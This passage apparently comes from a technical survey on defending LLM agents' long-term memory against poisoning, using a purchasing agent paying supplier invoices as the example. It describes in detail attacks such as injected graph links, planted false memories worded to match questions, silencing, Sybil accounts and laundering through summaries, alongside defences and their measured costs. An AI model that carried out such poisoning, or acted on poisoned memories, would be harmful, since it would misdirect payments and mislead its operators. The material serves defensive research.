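A company could limit how outsiders steer its purchasing agent by letting the agent find their records while preventing the links in those records from changing which of the company's own records it reads. This would be better than refusing everything outsiders write, which would stop the steering but also lose their delivery notices, price lists and honest announcements.

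Fei and colleagues compared several defences on LoCoMo's two-person conversations, turning each conversation into a HippoRAG 2 graph containing both speakers' turns. One speaker's agent asked questions while the other speaker attacked, and then they swapped roles, for a total of 694 questions. More than half of these needed a turn by the other speaker, so a defence could not succeed by ignoring that speaker. The attacks added links in six patterns, which targeted a wrong turn, wrong entities or an entity in the correct turn.

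The table shows how much recall is lost when nobody attacks. Recall is the share of the needed turns that reach the top five, and it is 39.5% with no defence. The table also shows how often at least one correct turn was in the top five during an attack, compared with about 59% before it.

| Defence | Recall lost without an attack (points) | Correct turn selected under the six attacks |
|---|---|---|
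| None | 0 | 47.2–58.6% |
| Refuse the other speaker's writes | 17.9 | 31.7% |
| Remove all the other speaker's links | 6.4 | 47.8% |
| Drop selected turns within one step of a suspect link | 18.5 | 47.2–58.6% |
| Drop selected turns within two steps | 39.4 | 0.6–16.9% |
| Cap each speaker's share of an entity's links at 25% | 1.9 | 50.7–58.2% |
| Restart the walk from the questioner's own nodes | 18.3 | 25.4–31.3% |
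| Own-records rule | −0.1 | 58.6–58.8% |

The figures for the cap and the restart come from a second run on 665 of the questions, in which the undefended memory scored 48.4–58.9%.

### Refusing writes, cutting links and dropping records

Refusing the other speaker's writes makes the memory immune to all six attacks, but it harms retrieval more than any of them does. With this defense, the correct turn reached the top five for 31.7% of questions, compared with 47.2% under the worst attack on an undefended memory.

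Removing only the other speaker's links leaves that speaker's turns in the store, but retrieval can no longer reach them through shared entities. The result, 47.8%, is about the same as under the worst attack, and the company would get it every day, even without an attack.

An operator might instead let the selector run, then drop any selected record near a suspect link and fill the gap from further down the ranking. Dropping records within one step of the link helps when it points to a single wrong turn, because that turn is removed, but doesn't help when it points to an entity. Dropping records within two steps removes the ones the agent needs. The attacker's link starts at an entity in the question, such as the supplier's node, so the registry record is also within two steps of the link. When the model answered from the remaining records, its accuracy fell by 17.7 points, compared with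 2.4 points for the attack alone.

### Caps and trusted starting points

A cap limits how much of an entity's total link weight one writer can hold. A 25% cap worked well against links to an entity in the correct turn, raising the rate from 48.4% to 58.2%. Against the lighter attacks on wrong entities, it did slightly worse than no defence because it also weakens honest links. Caps of 10% and 50% did not solve this problem either.

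To counter link farms in web search, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, restarted the walk only from sites that a person had vetted. They examined 1,250 candidates and accepted 178, in an index of 31 million sites. Trust flows from these sites along their links and weakens with distance. When the researchers divided the ranking into 20 groups, the top five groups contained virtually no spam. With ordinary PageRank, almost 20% of the sites they checked in the second group were spam.

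TrustRank assumes that good sites seldom link to bad ones. Gyöngyi and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails on an unmoderated message board, where spammers can post links on a good site. In their example of seven web pages, a bad page with one link from a good page scored 0.13, slightly more than one of the good pages did. Another good page scored zero because nothing linked to it. A graph memory that accepts links from any writer has the same weakness as the message board.

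Fei and colleagues adapted TrustRank by moving half of the restart weight to nodes that the questioner's side had written. This lowered recall by 18.3 points because the other speaker's turns became harder to find. It also did not stop the attacks, since the walk could still follow the attacker's links.

### The own-records rule

Fei and colleagues propose a different limit, the own-records rule. It deletes nothing from the store. When the selector searches on the company's behalf, it handles the links as follows:

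1. It looks up who wrote each link.
2. It keeps links from the company, from parties the company trusts and from the memory system itself, as well as links that the company's own records also support.
3. It keeps an outsider's link if at least one end is a record by the same outsider.
4. It ignores the outsider's other links for this search.
5. It runs the usual ranking on the remaining graph.

A small graph shows the effect. S is the supplier's node, where the walk starts. R is the supplier's registry record, D is a delivery note, N is an outsider's web note and W is a different company's registry record. The numbers are link weights.

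```
R             N
  \ 1     1 /
    \     /
       S
    /     \
  / 1     3 \
D             W
```

The company wrote the links on the left, and the outsider wrote those on the right. The link from S to N touches the outsider's own note, so it counts. The link from S to W touches no record of the outsider's, so the selector ignores it. With a restart chance of one half and all restarts at S, the records score as follows:

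| Record | Before the link to W | With the link, no rule | With the link and the rule | Rule, with N linked to W instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, correct registry record | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| D, delivery note | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| N, web note | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.111 | 0.121 |
| W, wrong registry record | 0 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.030 |

Without the rule, the wrong company's record comes first. In the last column, the outsider adapts by linking the web note to W with a weight of 1. That link counts because it touches the note, but the walk can now reach W only through N. Whatever the link's weight, W can score at most half as much as N. If W is selected, N is too, so checking who wrote each selected record will reveal the outsider's note.

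The rule also preserves legitimate connections. If an invoice shows only a trading name and a web page gives the legal name of the company behind it, the selector ignores the page's direct link between the two names but can still go through the page's record to the legal name, and then to the registry.

On LoCoMo, the rule kept the correct turn in the top five for 58.8% of questions under most attacks. With an ideal defence that deleted exactly the right links, the figure was 59.1%. The rule also prevented all 36 misdirected transfers in the ledger and shared-memory tests.

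The limit sometimes makes retrieval worse, though. When the other party had written the first passage needed for every multi-step question, recall fell by up to 3.2 points, because some useful paths used that party's links between entities. On Graphiti's communities, with no attack, the agent saw the right community for 71.0% of questions, down from 84.5%. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points, within the margin of error, but it started at only 10.7%, so that test could hardly have shown a large drop.

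### Text can also move the starting point

An outsider can influence the walk without adding a suspicious link. In HippoRAG 2, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues let the walk restart at every stored passage as well as at the entities that match the question. A passage's restart weight is proportional to its similarity to the question, multiplied by 0.05 so that passages don't outweigh the entities. An outsider's page that closely matches the question therefore receives some restart weight and passes part of it to its neighbours.

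Under the own-records rule, a walk that restarts at an outsider's record ends there. The record can still rank well because of its text, but none of its score passes to other records.

HippoRAG 2 also divides an entity's restart weight among the passages that name it, so an outsider could dilute the supplier's weight by publishing many pages that name the supplier. To prevent this, the rule divides the weight only among passages from the company, parties it trusts and the system.

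Fei and colleagues tested an attacker who submitted 20 short passages for each starting entity. They counted unseen changes, meaning changed selections that contained none of the attacker's records. With no defence, 26.5% of 200 questions had an unseen change. Filtering links alone raised this to 62.0%. Stopping the outsider's restart weight from spreading lowered it to 24.5%, and protecting the entities' weights lowered it to 8.0%. None of the remaining changes removed the correct record.

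### How much influence remains

Let $\omega$ and $\omega'$ be the company's walk scores before and after an outsider's write, leaving out walks that restart at the outsider's records. Let $A$ be the outsider's records that touch a link the outsider added or changed. If the restart weights elsewhere stay the same, then on all records the outsider doesn't own,

$$\lVert\omega'-\omega\rVert_1 \le \frac{2}{\alpha}\bigl(\omega(A)+\omega'(A)\bigr).$$

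The left side is the sum of the absolute changes in score. The right side depends on the total score of the outsider's own records.

To prove this, we can compare the old and new walks while making them take the same steps wherever possible. Every changed link has an end in $A$, so the walks can stay together until one of them enters $A$, and if neither does, they end at the same node. A walk that enters $A$ has a chance $\alpha$ of stopping there at once, so the chance of entering $A$ is at most $\omega(A)/\alpha$ for the old walk and $\omega'(A)/\alpha$ for the new one.

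The bound is loose. In the last column of the five-node example, the changes to the other records add up to 0.04, while the bound is 0.93. In tests of attackers adding up to 80 records, the actual change was typically about 5% of the bound. An operator can be sure that an outsider whose records hold almost no score has almost no influence, but a high bound does not mean that an attack would work.

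A more permissive filter would lose the guarantee. If the selector gave any weight to the outsider's link from S to W, an outsider who had written no records could move the walk, even though $A$ would be empty and the right side of the formula would be zero. Fei and colleagues prove that this applies to any filter that judges each link separately by its writer and by which of its ends that writer owns. The own-records rule already keeps every other link, so no such filter can keep more without losing the guarantee. The proof covers only PageRank, and the evidence for communities and mention counts is experimental.

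The filtered walk takes 0.04 to 0.05 seconds per question, or 1.9% to 3.2% of the total response time. Recomputing communities for one party takes less than 0.01 seconds, but the new communities need new summaries. On Graphiti, writing these summaries took about 46 calls to a 72-billion-parameter model for each party, and the calls must be repeated when the graph changes.

The same principle applies to changes to existing records. One contradicting turn by the other speaker made Graphiti mark the correct fact as expired for 158 of 187 targets. An agent that searched only unexpired facts then got 64% of its previously correct answers wrong. When an expiry counted only if the questioner or the fact's original writer had caused it, the agent got one answer wrong.

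### Silencing the starting entities

An attacker who knows the rule can still publish many records that mention the supplier, and each record's link to the supplier's node counts because the attacker owns the record. If the node's existing links had a total weight of 3 and the attacker added 27 records with links of weight 1, nine tenths of the walks leaving the node would go to the attacker's records. Those walks could only return to the node, so much less of its score would reach the registry record.

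Fei and colleagues call this silencing. It removes the boost that other records get from the starting entities, but not the score a record earns from its own text. In the conversations they studied, even complete silencing would push the correct turn out of the top five for only 9.7% of questions. An attacker needed thousands of records, more than the whole conversation contained, to reach that limit. For about three quarters of the affected questions, the top five then included one of the attacker's earlier turns, so a check on who wrote the retrieved turns could detect the loss. The loss would go undetected for the rest, which were 2.4% of all questions.

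Some attackers can exceed that 2.4%. When the researchers let an attacker choose the best entities for each question separately, with up to 1,024 records, the unseen loss reached 9.5%. This attacker would have to know the questions in advance, which is plausible when a company asks about the same supplier's invoices every month.

No filter can prevent silencing if it leaves full weight on the links between an outsider's records and the entities those records mention. The company can reduce silencing by capping the total weight that one writer may attach to a starting entity, though the cap also limits honest writers with a lot to say.

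### One attacker with many names

A cap on each writer works only as well as the system can tell writers apart. If each writer may hold 25% of the supplier's link weight, an attacker with three accounts can hold 75%. Researchers call this a Sybil attack. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, reviews the main theoretical results. Douceur showed that, under realistic assumptions, no system can rule out false identities unless a central authority vouches for each participant's identity. Cheng and Friedman proved that every reputation measure that treats all participants symmetrically is vulnerable to Sybil attacks, although some asymmetric measures are not.

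Personalized PageRank is asymmetric because it starts from chosen nodes. According to *MeritRank* (2022), an asymmetric measure gives a participant a positive score only if a path leads from the starting node to that participant, but one attacker can still create many identities that each earn the same reputation.

Defences for social networks count the connections between honest users and false accounts. *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013) explains that SybilLimit admits on the order of $\log n$ false identities for each such connection in a network of $n$ people. This limit is useful when honest people rarely accept strangers as friends. In a graph memory, connections are not scarce in this way, because naming the supplier is enough to create one.

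The influence bound handles false identities better than a cap does. Its proof also works for a group of writers if $A$ contains all their records, because every link they changed still has an end in $A$. An operator who cannot tell which accounts have the same owner can treat all untrusted writers as one group when calculating the bound.

Two false accounts could get around the rule for assigning links. HippoRAG 2 automatically links names with similar embeddings as synonyms. Fei and colleagues assign such a link to a writer only if one of the names appears solely in that writer's records. Otherwise the link belongs to the system, and every search uses it. If both false accounts mentioned an invented name that resembles the supplier's, its synonym links would count as the system's. In a test with a single attacker, such names formed a bridge for 29 of 200 targets but caused no unseen changes.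 The company could close this gap by requiring a trusted writer to have mentioned both names.

### When the agent is the only named writer

Many agents save everything under their own name, including what they read on the web. The own-records rule then has no effect, because every link appears to come from the same trusted writer. A web page could connect the supplier to another company's registry record, and the selector would treat that link as the agent's own.

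The page therefore has to count as the writer of any link the agent extracts from it, and of the note that holds its claim. In MAP-Graph, Wang and colleagues record the agent that wrote an item separately from the source that agent observed, and the own-records rule has to use the source. The platform, not the agent, has to set this source, as in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*.

A web address is a practical starting point for identifying the source. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labels everything an agent reads with the page's origin (its protocol, host name and port) and carries the label over to text the agent generates from it. This is meant to stop agents from leaking data between websites, but a memory could store the same label with each link. Labeling slowed the browser by only 2% to 6%.

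Origins and authors do not always correspond one to one. One publisher can have several origins, since an address with "www" and the same address without it count as different origins. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe spammers with thousands of host names that all lead to one machine. A single page can also contain material from many parties. In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) found that the browser's usual method attributed 58.7% of third-party elements on 1,270 real pages to the site itself. Iqbal's software traces each element to the script that created or changed it, which catches many of these cases. But it treats everything the site's own server sends as trusted, so a customer review stored on that server would still count as the site's content.

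The purchasing agent is safest if it uses the narrowest source it can identify to decide whether a link touches its writer's own record, and if it applies a single cap to all web sources together at the supplier's node, as for repeated claims. If the agent extracts a link from a summary of both the registry and a web page, it should attribute the link to the page unless a registry record independently supports it. Links stored before the system began recording sources need to be extracted again from the original text. Until then, the selector should leave them out of searches that lead to payments.

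## Using trust to rank retrieved memories

The own-records rule limits what an outsider's links can do, but an outsider can still win a high place by wording a page like a question that employees often ask. To counter this, the selector can take an item's trust level into account in four ways:

- Add trust to relevance. The selector ranks items by $w_s\,\text{sim} + w_t\,\tau$, where $\text{sim}$ is the item's similarity to the query, $\tau$ is its trust value, and the weights $w_s$ and $w_t$ set how much each counts.
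- Multiply relevance by trust, so that the score is $\text{sim}\times\tau$.
- Set a threshold. The selector drops every item below a minimum level of trust and ranks the rest by similarity.
- Limit the places. The selector ranks items by similarity but lets untrusted ones fill only a few of the places in the model's context.

MAP-Graph uses a multiplier, but it first removes every item that the agent has no permission to read. Wang and colleagues keep the two steps separate because a private record that matched the query closely enough could still be selected if a missing permission only lowered its score. Removing items for low trust would also deprive the agent of evidence that is merely less reliable.

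A trust multiplier helps only if false items have lower values than true ones. In *Membrane* (2026), a safety guard retrieves stored items ranked by similarity times weight. When an attacker wrote items directly into the store at full weight, they appeared in 3.5% to 9.2% of the retrieved sets, and a second check removed only 35% to 44% of them. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) adjusts trust according to results, adding 0.03 after a successful task and subtracting 0.05 after a failed one. An item's trust therefore tends to rise if more than 62.5% of the tasks that use it succeed, whether or not the item contributed to them.

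A threshold works only if trust scores separate good items from bad ones, and the scores in the hospital-records experiment by Sunil and colleagues did not. *SAFE-Mem* varies the threshold with the request, so a claim from a web page passes if the user asks what the page said, but not if the user asks for a company policy.

### An attack with plain sentences

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi tested the additive method in Aegis, an open-source memory layer from Karunanidhi's own company. The test data came from LongMemEval, whose 500 questions each have a chat history of about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens. Aegis stored each exchange between user and assistant as one memory, about 250 per question, and retrieved 15 for each question. Claude Sonnet 5 had to answer from those 15 alone, or say that they did not contain the answer. Before the attack, it answered 86.0% of the 500 questions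 correctly.

For each of 120 of the questions, another model received the question and its correct answer and wrote three short exchanges that stated a plausible wrong answer in the question's key words. This added 360 false memories, or 1.2% of the store. They contained no instructions or trigger phrases, and nobody tuned their wording against the retriever. Aegis stored them as untrusted and the genuine history as internal.

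The table shows the results for these 120 questions. Utility retained is accuracy as a share of the clean store's accuracy.

| Store and ranking | Accuracy | Utility retained | Places filled by false memories | Questions with a false memory ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean store | 0.850 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned, trust ignored | 0.300 | 35% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Poisoned, shipped trust weight | 0.317 | 37% | 20.0% | 87% |
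| Poisoned, raised trust weight | 0.475 | 56% | 8.8% | 2% |

Three places out of 15 are 20%, so with trust ignored, all three false memories reached the model every time.

This attacker knew the questions in advance, but partial knowledge may be enough. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, added five documents containing words picked at random from a target query to a scientific collection. On longer queries, two words got at least one of these documents into the top ten 39.5% of the time, and four words did so 89.5% of the time. Two words were only about a fifth of a query, not counting very short and common words.

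Aegis also screens each memory before storing it. It validates the format, searches for passwords and other secrets, and applies rules for known injection phrases. In some cases, including when the content is untrusted, it can use a language model to check the memory. The full pipeline caught 83.2% of 250 indirect injections but rejected none of the 360 false memories.

In its abstract, *Utility Under Attack* pairs that recall with a false-alarm rate of 1.5% on harmless text containing suspicious words. But the detailed results give that rate for the version without the language model, which caught 62% of the injections, and 3.5% for the full pipeline. Two other detectors had a false-alarm rate of 42.8%, so the screening was not unusually weak. However, the search for secrets accounted for all of that 62%, because the injected text, unlike the false memories, contained strings that looked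 like passwords or keys.

### How much similarity trust can outweigh

The table's third row shows that the shipped trust weight made almost no difference, and the scoring formula explains why. Aegis's score has further terms, such as age and past usefulness, which we can assume are equal for two items. An untrusted item $u$ then ranks above a trusted item $t$ when

$$w_s\,\text{sim}_u + w_t\,\tau_u > w_s\,\text{sim}_t + w_t\,\tau_t.$$

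Rearranging gives

$$\text{sim}_u - \text{sim}_t > \frac{w_t\,(\tau_t-\tau_u)}{w_s}.$$

The right-hand side is the margin, the largest advantage in similarity that trust can outweigh. (The text of *Utility Under Attack* states this inequality the wrong way round, but its chart has it right.)

On Aegis's scale, internal items have a trust value of 0.7 and untrusted ones 0. The shipped weights are $w_s = 0.60$ and $w_t = 0.15$, so the margin is $0.15\times0.7/0.60 = 0.175$. The raised weights, $w_s = 0.45$ and $w_t = 0.35$, give a margin of 0.544. The false memories were 0.32 more similar to the question than the genuine evidence, which exceeds the shipped margin but not the raised one.

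Suppose an employee asks where to pay the supplier's invoice. The registry record of account A, stored as internal, has a similarity of 0.60 to this request. A forged web page naming a new account, C, has a similarity of 0.92, which is 0.32 higher. At the shipped weights, the registry record scores $0.60\times0.60+0.15\times0.7=0.465$ and the forged page scores $0.60\times0.92=0.552$, so the page ranks first. At the raised weights, the record scores 0.515 and the page scores 0.414, so the record ranks first.

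The raised weights can also hide useful outside material. Suppose the supplier really has moved to account B and has announced this on its website, in a notice with a similarity of 0.85. The store holds twenty routine internal notes about the supplier, each with a similarity of 0.40. At the raised weights, the notice scores 0.383 and each internal note scores 0.425, so the notice ranks below all twenty notes and falls outside the top 15.

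Karunanidhi concludes that an added trust term has no usable setting, because an attacker can raise a memory's similarity to the request by about as much as ordinary memories differ in similarity. The study measured only two settings, so the conclusion rests mainly on this argument. The supplier case also supports the conclusion, because the forged page and the genuine notice have the same trust level and the forged page matches the request more closely. Any score that rises with similarity and otherwise depends only on trust level will rank the forged page above the notice, so no weight, whether added or multiplied, can admit the notice and keep the forged page out.

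Karunanidhi also describes the raised weight as a hard exclusion of untrusted content. This is nearly true of ordinary text, but less true of text written to match the question. False memories still filled about 1.3 of the 15 places in the context (8.8%). An untrusted item can enter the context by outscoring only the fifteenth-best trusted item, which may match the question poorly.

### When untrusted items are harmless or necessary

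In this first experiment, only the false memories were untrusted, so the trust label identified them exactly. Karunanidhi built two mixed stores to remove that advantage.

In Corpus M, a random 20% of the exchanges without evidence became untrusted, and the same false memories were added. About 94% of the untrusted content was harmless. Raising the trust weight still increased accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700.

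Part of this gain probably came from removing distractors. The harmless untrusted exchanges fell from 6.6% of the places to none, and no answer depended on them. Karunanidhi therefore treats 0.700 as an upper limit on the benefit.

When trust was ignored on Corpus M, the model received genuine evidence for 99.2% of the questions but answered only 31.7% of them correctly. It usually failed because it read the attack's false memories alongside the genuine evidence.

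Corpus N contained no false memories, but the exchanges that held the answers were untrusted. Accuracy fell from 0.858 with trust ignored to 0.042 with the raised weight, because no evidence reached the model for any of the 120 questions. The model declined to answer in 96.2% of cases, which is safer than naming a wrong account. But an attacker could prevent the agent from finding genuine information by getting it delivered through an untrusted channel. A developer could do the same by accident, for example by giving the connection to the supplier registry too low a trust level.

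Corpus N is an extreme case. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional, so an agent with 10% of its evidence in untrusted items would lose about 10% of its answers. The study did not measure how much of the evidence in real systems is untrusted.

### Reserving places

Karunanidhi proposes setting a maximum and a minimum share of places among the retrieved memories for untrusted items. The maximum keeps the remaining places for trusted items, however well an attacker's text matches the question. The minimum prevents trusted items from crowding out all untrusted ones, but it also guarantees a place to the best-matching untrusted item, which may be the attacker's. Karunanidhi had not built this mechanism, and nobody seems to have published a direct test of it by early December 2026.

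In the supplier example, suppose the agent retrieves 15 items, of which at most three can be untrusted. The attacker publishes twelve forged pages, each with a similarity of 0.92. The store also holds the supplier's notice, the registry record and the twenty routine notes, with the same similarities as before.

| Rule | Forged pages | Supplier's notice | Registry record | Routine notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
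| Similarity only, or trust added at the shipped weights | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Similarity of untrusted items halved | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust added at the raised weights, or a threshold against untrusted items | 0 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| At most three untrusted items | 3 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| At most three untrusted items, and one per outside source | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 |

Halving the similarity of untrusted items moves the registry record to first place, but the forged pages keep their twelve places. A simple maximum admits three forged pages and leaves no room for the genuine notice. The last rule does better because it admits only one item from each outside source, which leaves room for the notice if all the forged pages come from one site. An attacker with three sites could still take all three places. A minimum share would not help, since the forged pages would fill it first.

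A maximum of three would have had no effect on Karunanidhi's own attack, because each question had exactly three false memories. A maximum of one would have removed two of them, but the third could still have done harm. With the raised weights, an average of 1.3 false memories per question remained, rarely in first place, and accuracy was still only 0.475. Some questions may have had three false memories and others none, so the average does not show exactly what effect a single false memory would have.

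A low maximum can also exclude evidence the model needs when that evidence is untrusted. In Corpus N, untrusted exchanges filled about 7.6 of the 15 places when trust was ignored. A maximum of one would leave only one of them, though a question may need facts from several. Adding places is not an easy solution, because the model handles a longer context less well. On a clean store, accuracy on questions that draw on several sessions fell from 0.742 with 15 places to 0.613 with 50.

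Untrusted items that are still retrieved should at least carry a label. In tests of *SAFE-Mem* with GPT-5.6-terra, attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time when claims that lacked the necessary authority were withheld, and 6.2% when they were shown with a label. With the older GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 6.2% to 19.6%, so labels protect some models much better than others.

The closest later experiment limits retrieved records by source instead of by trust. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied stores in which an agent had repeatedly retrieved an outdated answer and written it back as a new record. The store then received a verified correction, and the model read at most five records. Allowing only one record per source lowered accuracy from 0.825 to 0.651. The share of answers that repeated the outdated claim fell only from 10.6% to 9.5%, so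 the rule removed useful context but barely reduced the error.

The complete method of Li and colleagues also withheld outdated records and directed the model to the verified correction, reaching an accuracy of 0.920. When the correction was missing or unreliable, accuracy was 0.212 with the method and 0.378 without it.

Li and colleagues also tested a penalty that grew when the outdated answer took up too much of the context. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, this raised accuracy by 11 to 12 points in two memory systems and lowered it by 4 to 5 points in two others. With Kimi K2.6, the first two systems improved by about as much, and the other two barely changed. The penalty used the benchmark's labels for outdated records, which a deployed system would not have. The outdated records were also honest mistakes rather than attacks, so the experiment is weak evidence about a trust quota. It suggests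 that limiting places in the context is not enough unless the right answer is among the records that remain.

Selecting for variety is not a reliable substitute for a quota. Sung and colleagues tried a common method that favours items unlike those already selected, and the share of queries with at least one poisoned document in the top ten did not change. This measure would not show whether the number of copies fell.

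A system can also limit how long an unverified item is available. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes new items eligible for retrieval immediately but hides them if verification has not finished by a deadline. When the verifier had a backlog, the deadline reduced the median number of poisoned retrievals from 34 to 7. Under this rule, the supplier's notice would be available at once but would be hidden if it was not verified in time.

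### Measuring what remains useful

Researchers usually judge memory defences by the attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce the result the attacker wanted. A memory that never returns anything would have a perfect rate of zero, but its utility retained would also be zero. Corpus N had no attacker, so the attack success rate could not show that the defence removed almost every correct answer.

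*SAFE-Mem* compares two defences on MPBench that block attacks about equally well but differ widely in how often they return legitimate memories. With GPT-5.6-terra, attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time against the paper's implementation of Louck's design and 2.6% against SAFE-Mem. When users asked about things they had told the agent to remember, the implementation of Louck's design returned them 9.6% of the time and SAFE-Mem 86.3%, compared with 75.9% for an agent with no defence. Neither attack rate is strong evidence of how the systems would handle Karunanidhi's false memories, because *SAFE-Mem* treats false facts that claim no special authority as out of scope.

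Utility retained also has a weakness, because it counts a refusal and a wrong answer as equally bad. If the purchasing agent refuses, someone has to look up the account, but a wrong answer may send the money to a thief.

Accuracy can also stay the same while a defence removes good memories. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences on ordinary conversations with no attack. One defence, which asked a language model whether to trust each retrieved memory, withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of the questions. Accuracy changed by 0.6 points, which was not distinguishable from zero, but a blind audit found that 48 of 50 sampled removals had no justification in the memory's content. In the purchasing case, a wrongly withheld registry record might go unnoticed until the next invoice arrived.

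A company could test its own memory by asking about last year's invoices, first with the normal store and then with forged pages added. In each test, it should count right accounts, wrong accounts and refusals separately, and record how often the registry record failed to reach the model.

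## Controlling which memories may cause actions

No ranking rule could admit the supplier's genuine notice and keep out a forged page that matched the request more closely. The company can instead let the agent read both pages and restrict which actions they can cause. If an employee asks where the supplier banks, the agent can answer that the registry lists account A and that an unverified notice on the supplier's website gives account B. If the employee then asks it to pay an invoice, the agent must not take the account number from either page.

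This approach replaces a single trust score with a separate permission for each use. PPMF, the firewall in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, lets a memory from an outside source support a read-only lookup. Navigating to a page requires support from the user's own history, while purchases, password changes and other actions with external effects require a recorded user confirmation. PPMF takes the risk level from the tool's declared side effects, so the wording of a memory can't lower it. Attacks can still succeed if that level is wrong. When the researchers marked 10% of actions as less risky than they were, 11.2% of attacks succeeded.

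*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) applies the same separation to consent. A diary entry that reads "I should agree" records a thought, and only a separate event signed by the owner can change what the software may do.

The fields of a payment need different levels of protection. The account number determines who gets the money, while the remark on the bank statement can safely include text from a web page. The amount is harder to protect because it usually comes from the supplier's invoice, which is an outside document. The company could check the amount against its own purchase order.

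### The action check

Louck's design in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* is called TMA-NM, for "Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable". When the agent proposes a payment, a change of settings or another consequential action, software outside the language model takes these steps:

1. It finds the value that matters, such as the payee's account.
2. It collects the retrieved untrusted items that push this value. If there are none, it allows the action.
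3. It counts the independent trusted parties that support the value. If there are at least two, it raises the authority of the untrusted items and allows the action.
4. It looks for a fresh user approval of this exact action. If there is one, it uses up the approval and allows the action.
5. Otherwise, it refuses.

Suppose the agent has read the note about account B and proposes to pay 18,400 euros to that account. The critical value is the account number, which came from the untrusted note. The registry lists account A, so no trusted party supports account B. The four other web pages that repeat the number don't count, because they are also untrusted. Nobody has approved the payment either, so the software refuses it and the agent refers the invoice to the accounts department.

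A clerk then calls the supplier on a number from the company's files, learns that account B is genuine and approves the payment. The approval is a token tied to the tool, account, amount and time. It also contains a random number that prevents reuse, so the next invoice needs a new approval. When the agent proposes the same payment again, the software finds the matching token and allows the payment. If a forged page had meanwhile led the agent to switch to account C, the token would not have matched.

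The payment could instead pass at step 3 if the clerk enters account B in the registry and the bank's confirmation service reports that the account belongs to the supplier. Louck counts two parties as independent only if they have different cryptographic identities, belong to separate administrative domains and share no upstream data source. A company registry and a bank's service can meet this test, but two services from one vendor cannot.

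The published procedure has a gap at step 2 because it checks for untrusted items behind an account number but doesn't require a trusted one. If the model gets a digit wrong, the wrong number doesn't come from any stored item, so the procedure as written would allow the payment. PPMF is stricter because it blocks high-risk actions that have no trusted support.

Step 2 can also be too demanding. If a web page correctly repeats account A and the software treats that page as pushing the value, the registry counts as only one trusted party, so a routine payment needs a second one or an approval. An outsider could then burden the company with approval requests by publishing its suppliers' correct details. The payment software can avoid both problems by fetching the account directly from the registry, because the model never supplies the number.

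Another weakness is that step 3 raises the authority of the old web note, and the design never lowers it. If the supplier later moves to a third bank, the note about account B will still have that authority. Storing the confirmation as a new item and leaving the note unchanged would be safer.

### The verdict log

TMA-NM records each write, each rise in authority and each decision to allow or refuse an action. The entries form a hash chain, in which the fingerprint of each entry $e_i$ also depends on the one before it:

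$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,e_i).$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, and the bars mean concatenation. If someone later edits the entry that allowed the payment to account B, the stored hashes from that point on no longer match. Adding an entry takes one hash calculation and no model call.

An administrator who controls the whole log could still edit an entry and recompute every later hash. Detecting this requires someone else to keep a copy of a recent hash. In Alpay and Alpay's design, the verifier keeps an authenticated checkpoint for this purpose. They warn that even then the log may omit events, the server may show an old version, and different users may see different logs.

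After a bad payment, the log shows which parties vouched for account B. It can also reveal an unusual number of trusted writes from one tool, which may mean that someone has compromised the tool. The log doesn't prevent bad payments. When Louck removed it in a test, neither the attack success rate nor the agent's usefulness changed. Few agent systems seem to keep such a log. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang et al.) reviewed 71 works and found little reporting of tamper-evident records.

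### MEM-INV-Bench

Louck built MEM-INV-Bench to compare TMA-NM with earlier kinds of defence. It covers 12 domains, including procurement, payroll and healthcare, and five kinds of tool: payments, wire transfers, purchases, settings changes and sending data. Some planted items stay dormant until a later session, some redirect a tool, and some make the agent send data to the attacker. In the hardest versions, the attacker knows how TMA-NM works and adds phrases such as "Bank-confirmed" to the planted text.

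The main study used eight models from six companies, including GPT-5 chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows percentages pooled over the models. "Laundered" is the average for attacks that pass through a summary, a trusted tool's reply or several planted copies.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeed | Laundered attacks that succeed | Legitimate actions allowed, with two trusted sources | Legitimate actions allowed without asking, with no such sources |
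|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Scoring the content | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Tracing derivation links | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Labels within one session | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The last column is zero for TMA-NM because the software asks the user before acting on unconfirmed outside information. The check takes about 1.3 microseconds, while asking a language model whether an item looks malicious takes about two seconds.

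The rival defences in this table are fixed rules, each representing a class of systems. The content rule, modelled on SuperLocalMemory, allows an action if any supporting item looks harmless or if at least two items give the same value. The link rule, modelled on MemLineage, refuses an action if a surviving link leads to an untrusted ancestor, and otherwise trusts the item. The session rule, modelled on CaMeL and FIDES, allows every action on the assumption that memory contains nothing harmful.

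These rules largely determine the numbers. With no defence, laundered attacks succeeded 74% of the time through summaries, 68% through tool replies and 61% through planted copies, an average of 68%. The content rule blocks none of these, so its average is also 68%. The link rule blocks only planted copies, so its average is 47% (the mean of 74, 68 and 0). The session rule is assumed to give the same result as no defence.

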